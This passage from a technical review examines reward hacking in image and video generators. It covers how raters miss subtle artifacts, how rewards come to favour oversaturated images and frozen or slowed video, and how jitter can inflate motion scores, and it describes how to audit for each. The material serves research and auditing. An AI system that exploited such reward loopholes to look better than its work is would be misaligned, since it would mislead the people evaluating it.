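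The small sample of votes at 256 iterations was enough to expose the damaged generators but not to confirm that DDRL improved on the base model. All the published percentages are even numbers, which suggests 50 votes per comparison. If so, the narrowest of the three defeats was 3 wins to 16 losses, with 31 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. DDRL's victory over the base model would be 16 wins to 8 losses, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

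For their main study, Ye and colleagues collected about 9,600 votes from fifteen researchers. They stopped training after 128 iterations to reduce hacking and compared DDRL with the base model, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO in eight settings, which combined two model sizes, two rewards, and generation from text or from a starting image. DDRL won more votes than it lost in all 24 comparisons. With at most 400 votes per comparison on average, and assuming that half were ties, each lead has a margin of error of about ±7 points, even before accounting for repeated votes by the same raters. Thirteen of the 24 leads are smaller than that. DDRL's lead in every comparison is therefore stronger evidence for it than most of the individual results.

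Voters gave one overall answer, so their votes do not show what they disliked. Weaker agreement with the prompt may be one reason. With DanceGRPO on the smaller model, the reward's text-agreement score fell by 16% for text-to-video and 28% for image-to-video, even though the average reward was the highest of all the methods. Asking voters separately how well each video matched the prompt would have shown whether they noticed this decline.

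### The choice of opponent

A vote between two tuned models, such as the one in the human test of GRPO-Guard, does not show whether either is better than the base model. Ye and colleagues flag likely hacking when a method earns a higher reward than DDRL but fewer votes. In one such case, the smaller text-to-video model was tuned on VideoAlign. DanceGRPO earned a reward of 0.715, compared with 0.604 for DDRL, but lost the vote by 10.5 points. The base model lost to DDRL by 22.9 points in the same setting, so people might well have preferred DanceGRPO's videos to the base model's.

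DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by less than the base model did in seven of the eight settings. These results suggest that stopping at 128 iterations prevented the gross damage seen at 256. However, this comparison with the base model is indirect, and people may prefer A to B and B to C but still choose C over A, especially when the models have different strengths. Only a direct vote between DanceGRPO and the base model could show which one raters prefer.

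Ye and colleagues' text-rendering experiment with SD3.5-M also lacks a vote between DDRL and the base model. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO reached slightly higher text accuracy than DDRL, about 0.85 compared with 0.82, but lost to it in the votes by 53.0 and 22.1 points, respectively. Held-out ImageReward scores provide part of the missing comparison. They were 1.13 for the base model, 1.14 for DDRL, 1.03 for Flow-GRPO and 0.80 for DanceGRPO, which suggests that the last two had lost quality.

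Xu and colleagues ran a smaller test on three versions of SD3.5-M tuned on PickScore. Eight raters judged images from a pool of 30 prompts on visual quality, agreement with the prompt and aesthetic appeal, without knowing which method had produced each image. The researchers' own method received 51.4% of the preferences, GRPO-Guard 29.4% and DiffusionNFT 19.2%. Equal preference would give each model about 33%, so 51.4% is a larger lead here than in a two-way vote. If the third option does not change how people choose between the other two, the researchers' method would beat GRPO-Guard about 64% of the time in a direct comparison.

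Xu and colleagues give neither the number of votes nor an interval, and eight raters and 30 prompts leave considerable uncertainty. They conclude that the reward gains "do not merely reflect numerical over-optimization". The vote supports only the weaker conclusion that people preferred their generator's images to those from two others trained on the same proxy. All three could still be worse than the untuned SD3.5-M. Neither this vote nor the earlier test of GRPO-Guard compared a PickScore-tuned generator with the base model.

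### What a preference rate misses

Raters may prefer the same features that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose the more vivid of two pictures, a reward model trained on their votes will give vivid pictures higher scores, and a new group of raters may prefer them too. According to the Pinterest researchers, their tuned model's outputs had finer detail, vivid colours and high contrast. They also based their rater instructions on the documents ImageReward's developers gave their own annotators. The 80.3% result is therefore good evidence that the model met ImageReward's standard of quality, but weaker evidence that the standard was right.

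If the true reward is a person's immediate choice between two pictures, a popular but oversaturated image does not count as hacked. If the true reward also includes realism, or a plain style when the prompt specifies one, the auditor has to ask raters about those qualities. For photographic prompts, raters could say which image looks more like a real photograph. The sample should also include prompts for muted colours or simple drawings, where a preference for vivid images conflicts with the prompt.

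Raters comparing two single images also cannot see repetition across a set. The Pinterest researchers scored how unevenly the skin tones of generated people were spread across four categories, from 0 for an even split to 0.87 if everyone had the same tone. Tuning on ImageReward raised this score from 0.567 to 0.659. In a separate human test of a model tuned for skin-tone diversity, raters saw two sets of six images and chose the more diverse set. An auditor could use the same format to check for repeated faces or layouts.

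An average preference rate can hide rare failures. Suppose tuning ruins 2% of a generator's images. If raters never choose the ruined images but prefer the other 98% to the base model's images 60% of the time, the tuned model's overall preference rate is still 58.8%. A sample of 30 images has only a 45% chance of including a ruined one, and the auditor needs about 150 images for a 95% chance. Even if raters find no failures in n images, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, or 1% for a sample of 300.

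## What raters miss when artifacts are subtle

Checking a sample for rare failures works only if raters can recognize a failed image. Many raters miss small structural artifacts, such as slack strings on a tennis racket. The fault may be hard to see however long they look, they may answer too quickly, or their attention may fall over a long session. These causes need different remedies, because extra viewing time won't help if untrained raters can't see the fault, and a shorter session won't slow down a rater who hurried from the start.

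### How missed faults change a vote

Suppose a hacked generator makes more vivid images than its base model, but each image has a small fault. A rater who notices the fault votes for the base model's clean image. A rater who misses it picks the hacked image 65% of the time. If a share n of raters notice, the hacked model receives 0.65 · (1 − n) of the votes. At a notice rate of 50%, it gets 32.5% and loses. At 20%, it gets 52% and wins, even though the images are the same. The hacked model wins whenever the notice rate is below about 23%.

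Collecting more votes would not help, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong answer.

If only some of the hacked images have the fault, raters have fewer chances to catch it, so n in the formula becomes n times the share of hacked images that have the fault.

| Raters who notice the fault | Hacked model's votes, fault in every image | Hacked model's votes, fault in half the images |
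|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 52% | 58.5% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 49% |
| 80% | 13% | 39% |
| 100% | 0% | 32.5% |

When fewer than 23% of the images are faulty, the hacked model wins even if every rater notices every fault. A 52% win rate can therefore mean that raters missed a common fault, or that they noticed a rare one but preferred the hacked model's other images. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs separate estimates of how often the fault occurs and how often raters notice it.

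### Viewing time

The best evidence on viewing time comes from generated images. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) asked visitors to a public website whether each picture was a real photograph or AI-generated. After a visitor's first five pictures, the site chose the display time at random.

| Display time | Generated images recognized as such | Generated images that most viewers took for real |
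|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 17% |

Most of the benefit of longer viewing comes in the first 10 seconds, and there is almost none after 20. Even with unlimited time, 17% of images still fooled most viewers, which is the best available estimate of the share that are hard to detect.

Extra viewing time helped most with what Kamali and colleagues call functional implausibilities, meaning objects that could not work as drawn. When viewing time went from 1 second to unlimited, accuracy improved by 18% on images with these faults, compared with 11% for faults of anatomy or style. Only 54% of judgements identified an image containing an asymmetrical tennis racket with slack strings as generated, compared with 84% for an image with malformed fingers. Even an image with several faults (a malformed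 hand, an oddly shaped table and unnaturally soft skin) was recognized only 38% of the time.

People also seem to look at bodies first. Of the comments visitors left, 61% mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional faults. When the researchers examined 218 of the harder images, they found functional faults in 59% and anatomical faults in 51%. The comparison is loose because the comments, which a language model sorted, also covered other images. Still, it suggests that a preference study will register anatomical faults, such as a sixth finger, more reliably than functional ones, such as a bent racket.

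A rough calculation connects these results to the voting illustration. Suppose people who notice nothing wrong call a generated image AI-generated as often as they wrongly say so of a real photograph. That false-alarm rate was 28% at 1 second and about 23% from 5 seconds on. The share who noticed something is then

n = (recognition rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate),

which gives 61% at 1 second and 77% at 20 seconds. At those notice rates, the hacked model in the illustration would get about 25% and 15% of the votes, so hurrying does not reverse the average result. It could for a harder image. Recognition of one of the published examples rose from 27% at 1 second to 70% at 20, which implies that almost nobody noticed anything at first and 61% did later. The hacked model's share would fall from 65% to 25%.

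These notice rates may not carry over to a preference study. A visitor could recognize an image as AI-generated by its glossy, film-like style without seeing any structural fault, so the share who noticed a particular artifact may be lower. But Kamali and colleagues picked the 450 most realistic images from more than 3,000, and faults in ordinary output are probably easier to see. A preference rater also has a second image for comparison.

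In *Optimal Presentation Duration for Video Quality Assessment*, Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues showed clips lasting between 1.5 and 10 seconds and found that viewers identified compression artifacts more accurately as the clips got longer. Compression usually damages much of the frame, so raters may need more time than this result suggests to notice a small local fault.

### Attention over a session

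The evidence on fatigue is weaker, and all of it comes from other tasks. Kamali and colleagues' experiment is a poor test of fatigue because 75% of their visitors saw 16 images or fewer.

The usual rule for session length comes from television. *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation BT.500, says a session should last no more than half an hour. It also tells experimenters to order the test conditions so that tiredness affects them equally, and to repeat some pictures to check whether viewers are consistent. The guidance on sessions gives no measurements of how quickly attention declines, so half an hour is a convention rather than a measured limit for spotting malformed hands.

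Studies of other rating tasks disagree about whether performance declines. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites earlier crowdsourcing research in which performance fell with session length and repetition. It also describes a project in which agreement on the sentiment of texts in three African languages declined from batch to batch, although its researchers did not investigate why. In *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests*, ratings of sound quality rose slightly but significantly towards the end of a long test. An equal rise for both models would cancel out in a paired vote, so fatigue distorts a preference rate only if it changes which image people choose, for example by making them miss more faults.

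The largest of these studies, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), analyzed about nine million annotations of photographs by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found almost no decline in accuracy. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing image regions and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other workers' answers. The median worker on the description task spent about 23 hours on it.

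Their result may not hold for subtle artifacts. The workers could stop whenever they felt tired, so those who tired quickly may have left before reaching 100 tasks. Describing a photograph is also easier than finding one malformed finger. Workers' descriptions did become slightly more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 82.4% to 78.4%, which suggests that accuracy on an easy task can stay level while effort declines a little. An auditor can measure the effect of fatigue directly by comparing how many known faults raters catch in the first and last ten minutes.

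### Short sessions and planted faults

Limiting sessions requires little beyond recruiting more people. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) describes a study with a timed break at the midpoint that participants could not skip. Each session also needs practice pictures. BT.500 recommends showing about five before the first session and three before later ones, and discarding the answers. Kamali and colleagues' data support this for generated images, because visitors at first called 63% of the pictures fake, and this bias shrank after only a few pictures.

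Longer viewing can add hours to a study. If a study needs 780 votes, raters need almost nine hours of viewing in total at 20 seconds per image, compared with just over two hours at 5 seconds. Ten seconds per image would capture most of the accuracy gain that Kamali and colleagues measured.

Auditors can measure how much raters miss by planting faults with known answers. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) paired generated videos with copies in which they had changed one property, for example by re-rendering the clip in 8 denoising steps instead of 50. For each of eight kinds of change, raters judged 45 altered pairs and 8 pairs in which both sides showed the same clip. The raters called all 64 identical pairs ties, so they were not imagining differences. They caught some changes every time, but they agreed with the intended answer for only 84% of the clips made in fewer steps. How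 often raters notice a fault thus depends on the kind of fault, so an auditor can't use one obvious fault to estimate how often they miss others.

Many studies use questions with known answers only to exclude careless participants. *KonIQ-10k* (2019), a paper on rating ordinary photographs, reports that an earlier experiment raised a measure of agreement between raters from 0.37 to 0.50 by requiring 70% accuracy on such questions. Higher agreement does not prove that raters detect more faults, because they also agree when they all miss the same one.

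Strict exclusion rules also remove many capable raters when the planted faults are subtle. The style-transfer study kept participants who passed at least five of six checks. If the faults were subtle, that rule would exclude about a third of raters who catch 80% of them, and the remaining panel would notice more faults than ordinary users do. The auditor could exclude people only for failing obvious checks and use the subtle ones to estimate the notice rate. If a panel catches only 20% of planted bent rackets, even a high preference rate can't show that the generator doesn't bend rackets.

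Planted faults can also teach raters what to look for. If every planted fault is a bad hand, raters will start checking hands and may neglect everything else. Mixing the types of fault and placing many of them late in the session both reduce this problem.

### Zoomed crops and marked regions

The auditor should show images at full resolution before using crops. Displaying a 1,024-pixel image at 512 pixels discards three-quarters of its pixels and may hide the fault. Enlarging part of an image should make small faults easier to find, but a crop can hide errors that involve the whole figure, such as a third arm. Crops also add work, because covering an image with crops a quarter of its width and height takes 16 views.

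Raters can also mark faults instead of voting. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, had three annotators examine each of about 18,000 images. The annotators clicked on regions that were implausible or did not match the prompt, then rated plausibility, agreement with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality from 1 to 5. Each click covered a disk with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height, or about 0.8% of a square image's area, so annotators could mark a flawed hand with a few clicks.

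Asking raters to mark faults, like asking them a yes/no question about faults, gives the auditor a fault rate for each model, however attractive the images are otherwise. Raters probably also notice a larger share of the faults when marking, because their task is to search for them. Measuring that gain would require people to vote on and mark the same images.

How a study combines its annotators' marks matters most for subtle faults. *Rich Human Feedback* averages the three annotators' maps, so a fault that one person finds gets a third of the weight of a fault that all three find. If each person independently has a 40% chance of noticing a fault, at least one of three will notice it 78% of the time, but a majority will do so only 35% of the time. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead passed each image through three rounds with different annotators to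 make the marking more complete. This also accumulates mistakes, so three other people rated their confidence in a sample of the marked faults. Most marks held up, but some remained controversial.

Annotating images this thoroughly takes a lot of work. Xiao and colleagues generated 52,000 images but ended up with 3,035 annotated ones, or about 6%. Twelve annotators outlined the faults and sorted them into seven categories. Video takes more work because a fault can move or change shape between frames. *BrokenVideos* (2025) trains fault-finding models on 3,091 flawed clips with hand-made masks, and on 748 clean clips so the models also learn what normal video looks like.

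Some newer methods reduce the human effort by having people mark locations and a model do the scoring. For the image-editing reward model in *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026), experts draw boxes around the edited regions, Gemini-3-Pro scores each region, and people audit the results. The boxes direct Gemini to the edited regions, but its scores still depend on what it can detect there.

### Trained annotators and automatic pre-screening

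Training can help raters who miss faults because they do not know what to look for. BT.500 recommends showing viewers examples of the expected impairments, using pictures that do not appear in the test. *CAS-IQA* (2025), a study of synthetic medical images of blood vessels, required its three graduate-student raters to score 200 practice images and reach a correlation above 0.7 before starting the real ratings. They then supplied a total of 32,085 ratings, with suggested breaks every 30 minutes. BT.500 normally recommends 15 viewers, and with only three, one person's habits can affect the whole dataset.

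Experts may also judge pictures differently from users. In *KonIQ-10k*, the crowd's average rating fell outside the range expected from experts for 50 of 187 photographs, and in one case professional photographers accepted an effect as artistic. Whether to count a fault that only an expert would find depends on the true reward. Such a fault may not matter in an image that people scroll past, but it does in one that a customer will print or study. Expert marking is best for measuring how often faults occur, while ordinary raters' responses show how much people object to them.

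Automatic pre-screening gives people fewer images to check by showing them only those that a detector flags. But the detector can flag only what it has learned to find. *ArtifactLens* (2026) tests its detector on five benchmarks, more than any earlier work according to the paper, but all five concern faults in images of people. Success on these benchmarks would not show that the detector can find a malformed storefront. *MagicMirror* (2025) balances its training batches between normal images and four main types of artifact, leaving out two rarer types that make up less than 1% of its data.

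Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad hands and 10% of bent rackets, and each fault appears in 10% of images. If people review only flagged images, they will find nine bad hands for every bent racket and conclude that bent rackets are rare. Reward tuning makes this mistake more likely, since it can create faults that were rare when the detector's developers collected their data. Auditors can also send raters a random sample of unflagged images to estimate what the detector misses.

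Tools that distinguish AI-generated images from photographs are a poor substitute for an artifact detector. Xiao and colleagues tested seven and found they were not consistently more accurate on images with visible artifacts. One focused mainly on smooth areas of the background.

### From missed faults to blind reward models

Missed faults can outlast the study if developers use the votes to train a reward model. Under the standard loss for preference models, the best-fitting difference between two images' scores is

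r(hacked) − r(clean) = ln[v / (1 − v)],

where v is the hacked image's share of the votes. In the illustration, a notice rate of 50% gives a difference of −0.73, so the reward model penalizes the faulty image. At a notice rate of 20% the difference is +0.08, and the reward model slightly favours it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can then turn even that small difference into a strong training signal.

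Existing reward models behave as if they had learned from such votes. PickScore was trained on votes from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset that supplied the images for Rich Human Feedback. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with the annotators' ratings of prompt agreement but at only 0.01 with their ratings of plausibility. HPS did little better than chance in Hong and colleagues' test on artifact pairs. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the Rich Human Feedback ratings reached a correlation of 0.39 with plausibility, so the encoder is not the whole explanation.

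Inattentive raters are only an inferred cause of this blindness. Raters may have seen the faults but cared more about the prompt or the colours. The pairs may also have contained little information about faults, since only about 10% of the Pick-a-Pic images were free of them. If faults occurred independently, 81% of pairs would contain two flawed images and 18% would contain exactly one, so even perfectly attentive raters would seldom compare a clean image with a flawed one. The correlation of 0.01 may also exaggerate the problem, because PickScore was trained to compare images for the same prompt, while the test pooled images from many prompts.

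Li and colleagues' experiment shows that a reward model can miss a fault that people see easily. Raters always noticed when a clip's segments were in the wrong order, but the best reward model in the main comparison chose the original only 60.8% of the time. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model not trained as a video reward model, did so 58.9% of the time. This kind of failure can therefore happen without careless votes.

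A controlled experiment could measure how much inattention contributes to missed artifacts. Two groups would vote on the same image pairs, one after a 1-second look and the other after marking any faults. The researchers would then train one reward model on each group's votes. If the model trained on the hurried votes were worse at detecting planted faults, the difference would have to come from how people looked at the images.

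## Video rewards and the loss of motion

A video generator can also raise its reward by reducing motion. Many video rewards include a term for temporal consistency, which developers add to penalize flicker and objects that change shape between frames. But neighbouring frames also become more alike when the subject slows down or stops, so the term rewards stillness as well as stability. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, call this failure motion collapse and study it in models that edit existing clips as instructed. If the instruction is to change a walking person's clothes, the person should still be walking in the edited clip.

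### Why a still clip scores well

A typical consistency score averages the similarity of neighbouring frames:

C = mean over t of cos(fₜ, fₜ₊₁)

Here fₜ is the feature vector of frame t. A clip that repeats one frame scores 1, the maximum, whatever the frame shows.

Even partly freezing a clip can raise its consistency score. Using DINO features, Li, Gao and colleagues measured an average consistency of 0.869 for original edits and 0.919 for copies that kept only every second frame and showed it twice. In such a copy, about half of the neighbouring frame pairs are identical and the rest skip a frame. For the average to reach 0.919, the pairs that skip a frame must have a similarity of about 0.838. This is only slightly below the original's 0.869, so the identical pairs more than make up for the loss. The copy and the original would have tied if skipping a frame had doubled the loss of similarity.

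Rewards that average separate frame scores can favour static clips. The average can't exceed the score of the best frame, so repeating that frame scores at least as well as moving. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* describes how training on HPSv3 alone pushed a generator towards static clips. The developers added a motion reward, which counteracted this while HPSv3 continued to improve visual quality.

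*Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (Ashutosh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same loophole in a reward based on how confidently a detector recognizes a person in each frame. A generator could get a perfect score by showing only the takeoff of a backflip and leaving out the harder mid-air part. The paper's full reward, HuDA, therefore also compares frames with captions for five successive phases of the action.

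### The motion ladder

To measure how strongly existing rewards favour stillness, Li, Gao and colleagues built a "motion ladder" from each edited clip. It has four versions of equal length:

- the original edit
- hold-2, which keeps every second frame and shows it twice
- hold-4, which keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times
- a frozen clip, which repeats the first frame throughout

The capture rate is the share of cases in which one of the three suppressed versions gets the highest score. The main test used 120 edits, 15 from each of eight editing models, taken from VE-Bench, a benchmark with human quality ratings. The composite reward in the table combines agreement with the instruction, preservation of the source video and temporal consistency. To compute warping error, software estimates how far each pixel moves between frames (optical flow), shifts the pixels of one frame accordingly,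 and measures how much the result differs from the next frame. A lower error counts as better.

| Score | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping error (lower is better) | 33.20 | 23.39 | 16.08 | 0.03 | 100% |
| DINO consistency | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Composite reward | – | – | – | – | 97% |
| Composite without consistency | – | – | – | – | 62% |
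| VideoScore-v1.1 | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| VideoReward, agreement with text | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |

With four candidates, random scoring would give a capture rate of 75%. VideoScore's 80% and VideoReward's 76% are therefore compatible with chance, while the rates of 97% and 98% show a real bias towards suppressed motion. Pairwise results are easier to interpret because chance is 50%. VideoReward rated the original above hold-2 in only 35% of cases, so it does favour the suppressed clip. VideoScore rated the original higher in 58% of cases, which is close to chance for 120 edits.

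VideoReward's overall score combines two opposite responses to the frozen clip. Its motion-quality head, which is supposed to judge movement, rates the frozen clip highest on average. Its text head rates the frozen clip lowest, perhaps because a clip without the action matches the prompt less well. The motion-quality result also matters for LongCat-Video, whose developers built their motion reward on VideoReward (also called VideoAlign). They fine-tuned the scorer on their own annotations, so their version may not have the same fault.

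A scorer that rejects frozen clips can still miss partial slowing. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a general-purpose VLM judge, scored a ladder made from edits by another video model, UniVideo. It gave the originals an average of 5.29 out of 7, hold-2 5.38, hold-4 5.29 and frozen clips 3.71. The features of the reward model that Li, Gao and colleagues started from showed the same pattern. A simple classifier trained on those features distinguished originals from frozen clips with 96.2% accuracy, but from hold-2 and hold-4 with only 52.9%.

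*IsoVRBench* reports a more favourable result for VideoReward's motion-quality head. In its Frame Hold test, Li, He and colleagues kept 8 to 12 frames of a generated clip and repeated each one until the next kept frame. The head scored the original higher in 71.6% of pairs, while human raters preferred it in 93%. These holds last longer than those in hold-2, so the jumps may be easier to detect. The *IsoVRBench* originals also come from a recent generator, Wan2.2, while the VE-Bench editors date from 2023 and 2024 and may produce more flicker, which holding frames would partly remove. Neither study tested these explanations, but the difference in results suggests that auditors should run the ladder on clips from their own generator.

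The number of frames a scorer sees also affects the result. A model that looks only at every second frame can receive the same images from the original and from hold-2. On Frame Hold, VideoReward's accuracy rose by 24.6 points, to 82.3%, between four frames and its best setting. But more frames did not reliably help models detect shuffled segments, and GPT-4.1 lost 6.6 points on that test.

### What people preferred

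People had little trouble with the mild holds that confused the scorers. Li, Gao and colleagues recruited 25 raters to judge which video in a pair better carried out the instruction. Each of the 100 pairs, which came from 30 source videos, received five votes. The raters had to watch each clip for at least 5 seconds.

| Comparison with the original edit | Votes for the original | Composite agrees with the human majority | Motion-quality head agrees |
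|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-2 | 96% | 23% | 20% |
| Hold-4 | 98% | 13% | 10% |
| Motion copied from another video | 100% | 60% | 30% |

For the last comparison, the researchers warped the first frame of the edit with optical flow from an unrelated video. The resulting video moves smoothly but doesn't show the right action. As a control, raters compared two genuine edits and chose the first one in 62% of 50 votes, which isn't significantly different from an even split.

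The analysis left out votes for "about the same", which could exaggerate a preference. But the reported intervals are about as narrow as the full number of votes would give, so either few raters chose that option or the intervals ignore the missing votes. Having five raters vote on each pair doesn't change the conclusion. Even if they had always agreed, leaving only 30 independent results for hold-2, the lower limit of the 95% interval would still be about 82%.

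The composite's poor results on the ladder are surprising because its scores match human ratings of ordinary edits fairly well. They had a rank correlation of 0.55 with VE-Bench's human quality ratings, compared with 0.46 for VideoReward and 0.18 for VideoScore. Ordinary edits from different sources rarely differ only in how much of the motion they keep, so a reward can rank them reasonably well and still score the stiller version of any one clip higher.

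### The same rewards under optimization

A reward that favours still clips in a test may not make a generator produce them, so Li, Gao and colleagues checked by tuning two video models with a version of DRaFT limited to the last denoising step. They measured motion as the average magnitude of optical flow, and the table shows how it changed from the start of tuning. The UniVideo column covers only sources whose initial edits contained real motion.

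| Reward used in tuning | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore, temporal consistency | −21% | −42% |
| Optical-flow reward | −35% | −88% |
| Motion-aware reward | +1% | +9% |

On UniVideo, the composite removed more than half of the motion, while CLIP-T, a measure of how well the frames match the prompt, rose by 0.05. An auditor who tracked only CLIP-T would have seen an improvement. The drop in motion across all the UniVideo sources was smaller, at 28%, because edits that barely moved at the start had little motion to lose.

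The 61% figure probably comes from very few videos. Li, Gao and colleagues report that their motion-aware reward did better than the composite on every source in the subset, with a one-sided sign-test p-value of 0.016. Six wins out of six would give that value. A separate experiment on UniVideo supports the direction of the effect. The researchers optimized the starting noise of individual clips instead of the model's weights, and motion fell by 55% while CLIP-T rose from 0.61 to 0.72.

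On CogVideoX-2b, the same composite increased motion by 19%. The ladder results didn't predict this increase, or the 42% drop in motion with VideoScore, which was near chance on the ladder. A reward's effect depends on which videos it scores highly and on which changes the generator can make easily. The 19% increase isn't necessarily an improvement, because optical flow magnitude also rises when the picture shakes.

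Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N ordinary outputs, caused no comparable loss of motion. It can choose only from clips that the generator already makes. If one clip in 10,000 is frozen, the best of 16 will be frozen at most 0.16% of the time, however highly the reward scores frozen clips. Tuning has no such limit, because each update can make frozen clips more common and the next update starts from the changed generator. A reward that looks safe in a best-of-N test may therefore fail in training.

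HuDA's experiments show that a reward's accuracy on existing videos can be a misleading guide to how well it works in training. Ashutosh and colleagues substituted a term based on optical flow for the comparison with phase captions. On pairs of existing videos, this version predicted human preferences 74.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the full reward. But when they tuned Wan 2.1 on each version, raters preferred the videos from the full reward in 90% of comparisons.

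*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap. Two versions of its reward model, trained with different losses, had almost the same accuracy, at 77.6% and 78.3%. When each was used as the reward for tuning HunyuanVideo, the resulting generators scored 0.869 and 0.900 on a VBench-2.0 measure of how realistic people look.

Lian and colleagues also tested their reward model on videos from generators absent from its training data, including Wan, Veo 3 and Seedance. Its accuracy on physical plausibility and deformed subjects was 80.1%, compared with 78.5% on videos from familiar generators. Its accuracy on agreement with the prompt fell from 79.0% to 60.3%. The accuracy of two simpler designs fell from about 72% to 32%, largely because they gave many videos identical scores. Accuracy on videos from familiar generators may therefore overstate how well a reward model will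 guide training.

None of these tests measures loss of motion. Lian and colleagues report that VideoReward's motion-quality score rose from −0.098 for the base HunyuanVideo to 0.330 after tuning. But the same motion-quality head gave higher scores to clips with suppressed motion on the motion ladder, so the increase doesn't show that the tuned generator's videos have as much motion as the base model's.

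### Slower clips and less jitter

A fall in measured motion can come from removing jitter as well as from losing real movement. *PhyMotion* (2026) provides the most useful data on this distinction. Its reward reconstructs a generated person's body in 3D, places it in a physics simulator, and scores joint movement, contact with the ground, and the forces the motion would require. A generator can easily get a perfect force score of 1 by showing a person standing still, because under the paper's formulas a motionless person needs no joint torque, exerts only normal body weight on the ground, and spends no mechanical effort.

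The researchers tuned two generators on this physics-based reward and measured motion with Dynamic Degree, a VBench metric based on optical flow. Dynamic Degree fell by 35% for Causal Forcing, from 0.631 to 0.411, and by 55% for FastWan, from 0.928 to 0.420. When they tuned Causal Forcing on VideoReward's motion-quality head instead, which had a 98% capture rate on the ladder, Dynamic Degree fell by only 10%.

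To see whether people noticed the change, three raters judged the pace of 250 videos from the original Causal Forcing model and 250 from the tuned one.

| Judgement | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast or jittery | 10% | 4% |
| Normal | 88% | 87% |
| Too slow | 3% | 8% |

If each percentage describes 250 independent clips, chance is unlikely to explain either the fall in jittery clips or the rise in slow ones. The drop in Dynamic Degree therefore probably reflects both less jitter, which is an improvement, and real slowing. An auditor who looked only at the share of normal clips would have missed both changes, because they almost cancel out.

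Gemini's judgements suggest that the generator did not simply avoid difficult actions. The share of videos that fully performed the requested action rose from 13.9% to 21.5%, and the share that did not perform it at all fell from 45.7% to 42.3%. These judgements are weaker evidence about speed, because a VLM judge can miss partial slowing. The paper also shows individual failures in which the tuned model suppressed or simplified a hard movement.

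In a separate study, raters preferred the tuned model on body structure, balance and how natural the motion looked. Its overall rating was 68 Elo points higher than the original Causal Forcing's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. None of the three questions was about whether the person moved enough, so the model may have lost few votes for its slower clips.

### How jitter inflates a motion score

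A generator can also exploit a reward added to restore motion. The simplest motion score averages the length of the optical-flow vectors over all pixels and frames, regardless of whether the movement makes sense. Shaking the whole picture raises this average even if the subject does nothing.

Li, Gao and colleagues made clips of this kind by shifting every frame independently by up to 6 pixels in each direction and rotating it by up to 2 degrees. The shifts alone move the picture by an average of about 6.3 pixels between frames. A person who crosses a 480-pixel picture in 80 frames moves 6 pixels per frame. If the person fills a fifth of the picture and the rest is still, the average flow is 1.2 pixels, so the shaking clip scores about five times as high.

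Li, Gao and colleagues used these jittered clips to train their motion-aware reward model. It receives the differences between successive frames as an extra input and learns to prefer the original to both suppressed and jittered versions. The finished model had a capture rate of 0% on the VE-Bench ladder and rejected jitter in every test case. When trained without the jittered examples, it still recognized hold-2 every time but rejected jitter only 53% of the time, close to chance, because it had learned to detect movement but not to distinguish a person walking from a shaking picture.

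Training on one kind of false motion may not generalize to others. When the clip contained smooth motion from another video, the finished model agreed with the human majority in 77% of cases, compared with 90% for hold-2.

An auditor can detect simple jitter by measuring the correlation between a point's successive displacements. If the point's position shifts independently in every frame, a move to the right tends to be followed by a move back to the left, and the correlation is −0.5. For smooth movement, the correlation is usually positive. This check won't catch a slow, meaningless drift or a camera pan added to increase the flow. For pans, the auditor can subtract the movement of the background before averaging.

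More motion is not always better, even without jitter. In the *PhyMotion* study, Dynamic Degree correlated at −0.135 with human judgements, so people tended to rate the more dynamic clips slightly worse. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) reports that tuning Wan2.1 on its reward raised Dynamic Degree from 58.6 to 70.8, while tuning on VideoReward lowered it. The published examples show stronger, continuous movement in a fight scene, but shaking could also raise the score.

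For edited videos, matching the source's motion is a better target than the raw amount of motion. On VE-Bench, a score for how closely an edit's motion matched its source correlated at 0.40 with human quality ratings, compared with −0.09 for the amount of motion. Text-to-video generators have no source to match, so the auditor has to check whether the action in the prompt takes place.

### An audit panel for video

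A video audit should report optical flow alongside the quality scores for both the base and tuned models, using the same prompts, seeds, clip length and frame rate. If the prompts include still scenes, the average flow can hide a loss of motion on action prompts, so the auditor can also report the share of nearly still clips among the action prompts.

Choosing clips because the base model's version moved a lot would bias the comparison, since a second sample from the same model would probably move less. Choosing clips by prompt, or measuring the base model's motion with new seeds, would avoid this. The bias probably doesn't explain the 61% loss on UniVideo, because the motion-aware reward left motion almost unchanged on the same subset.

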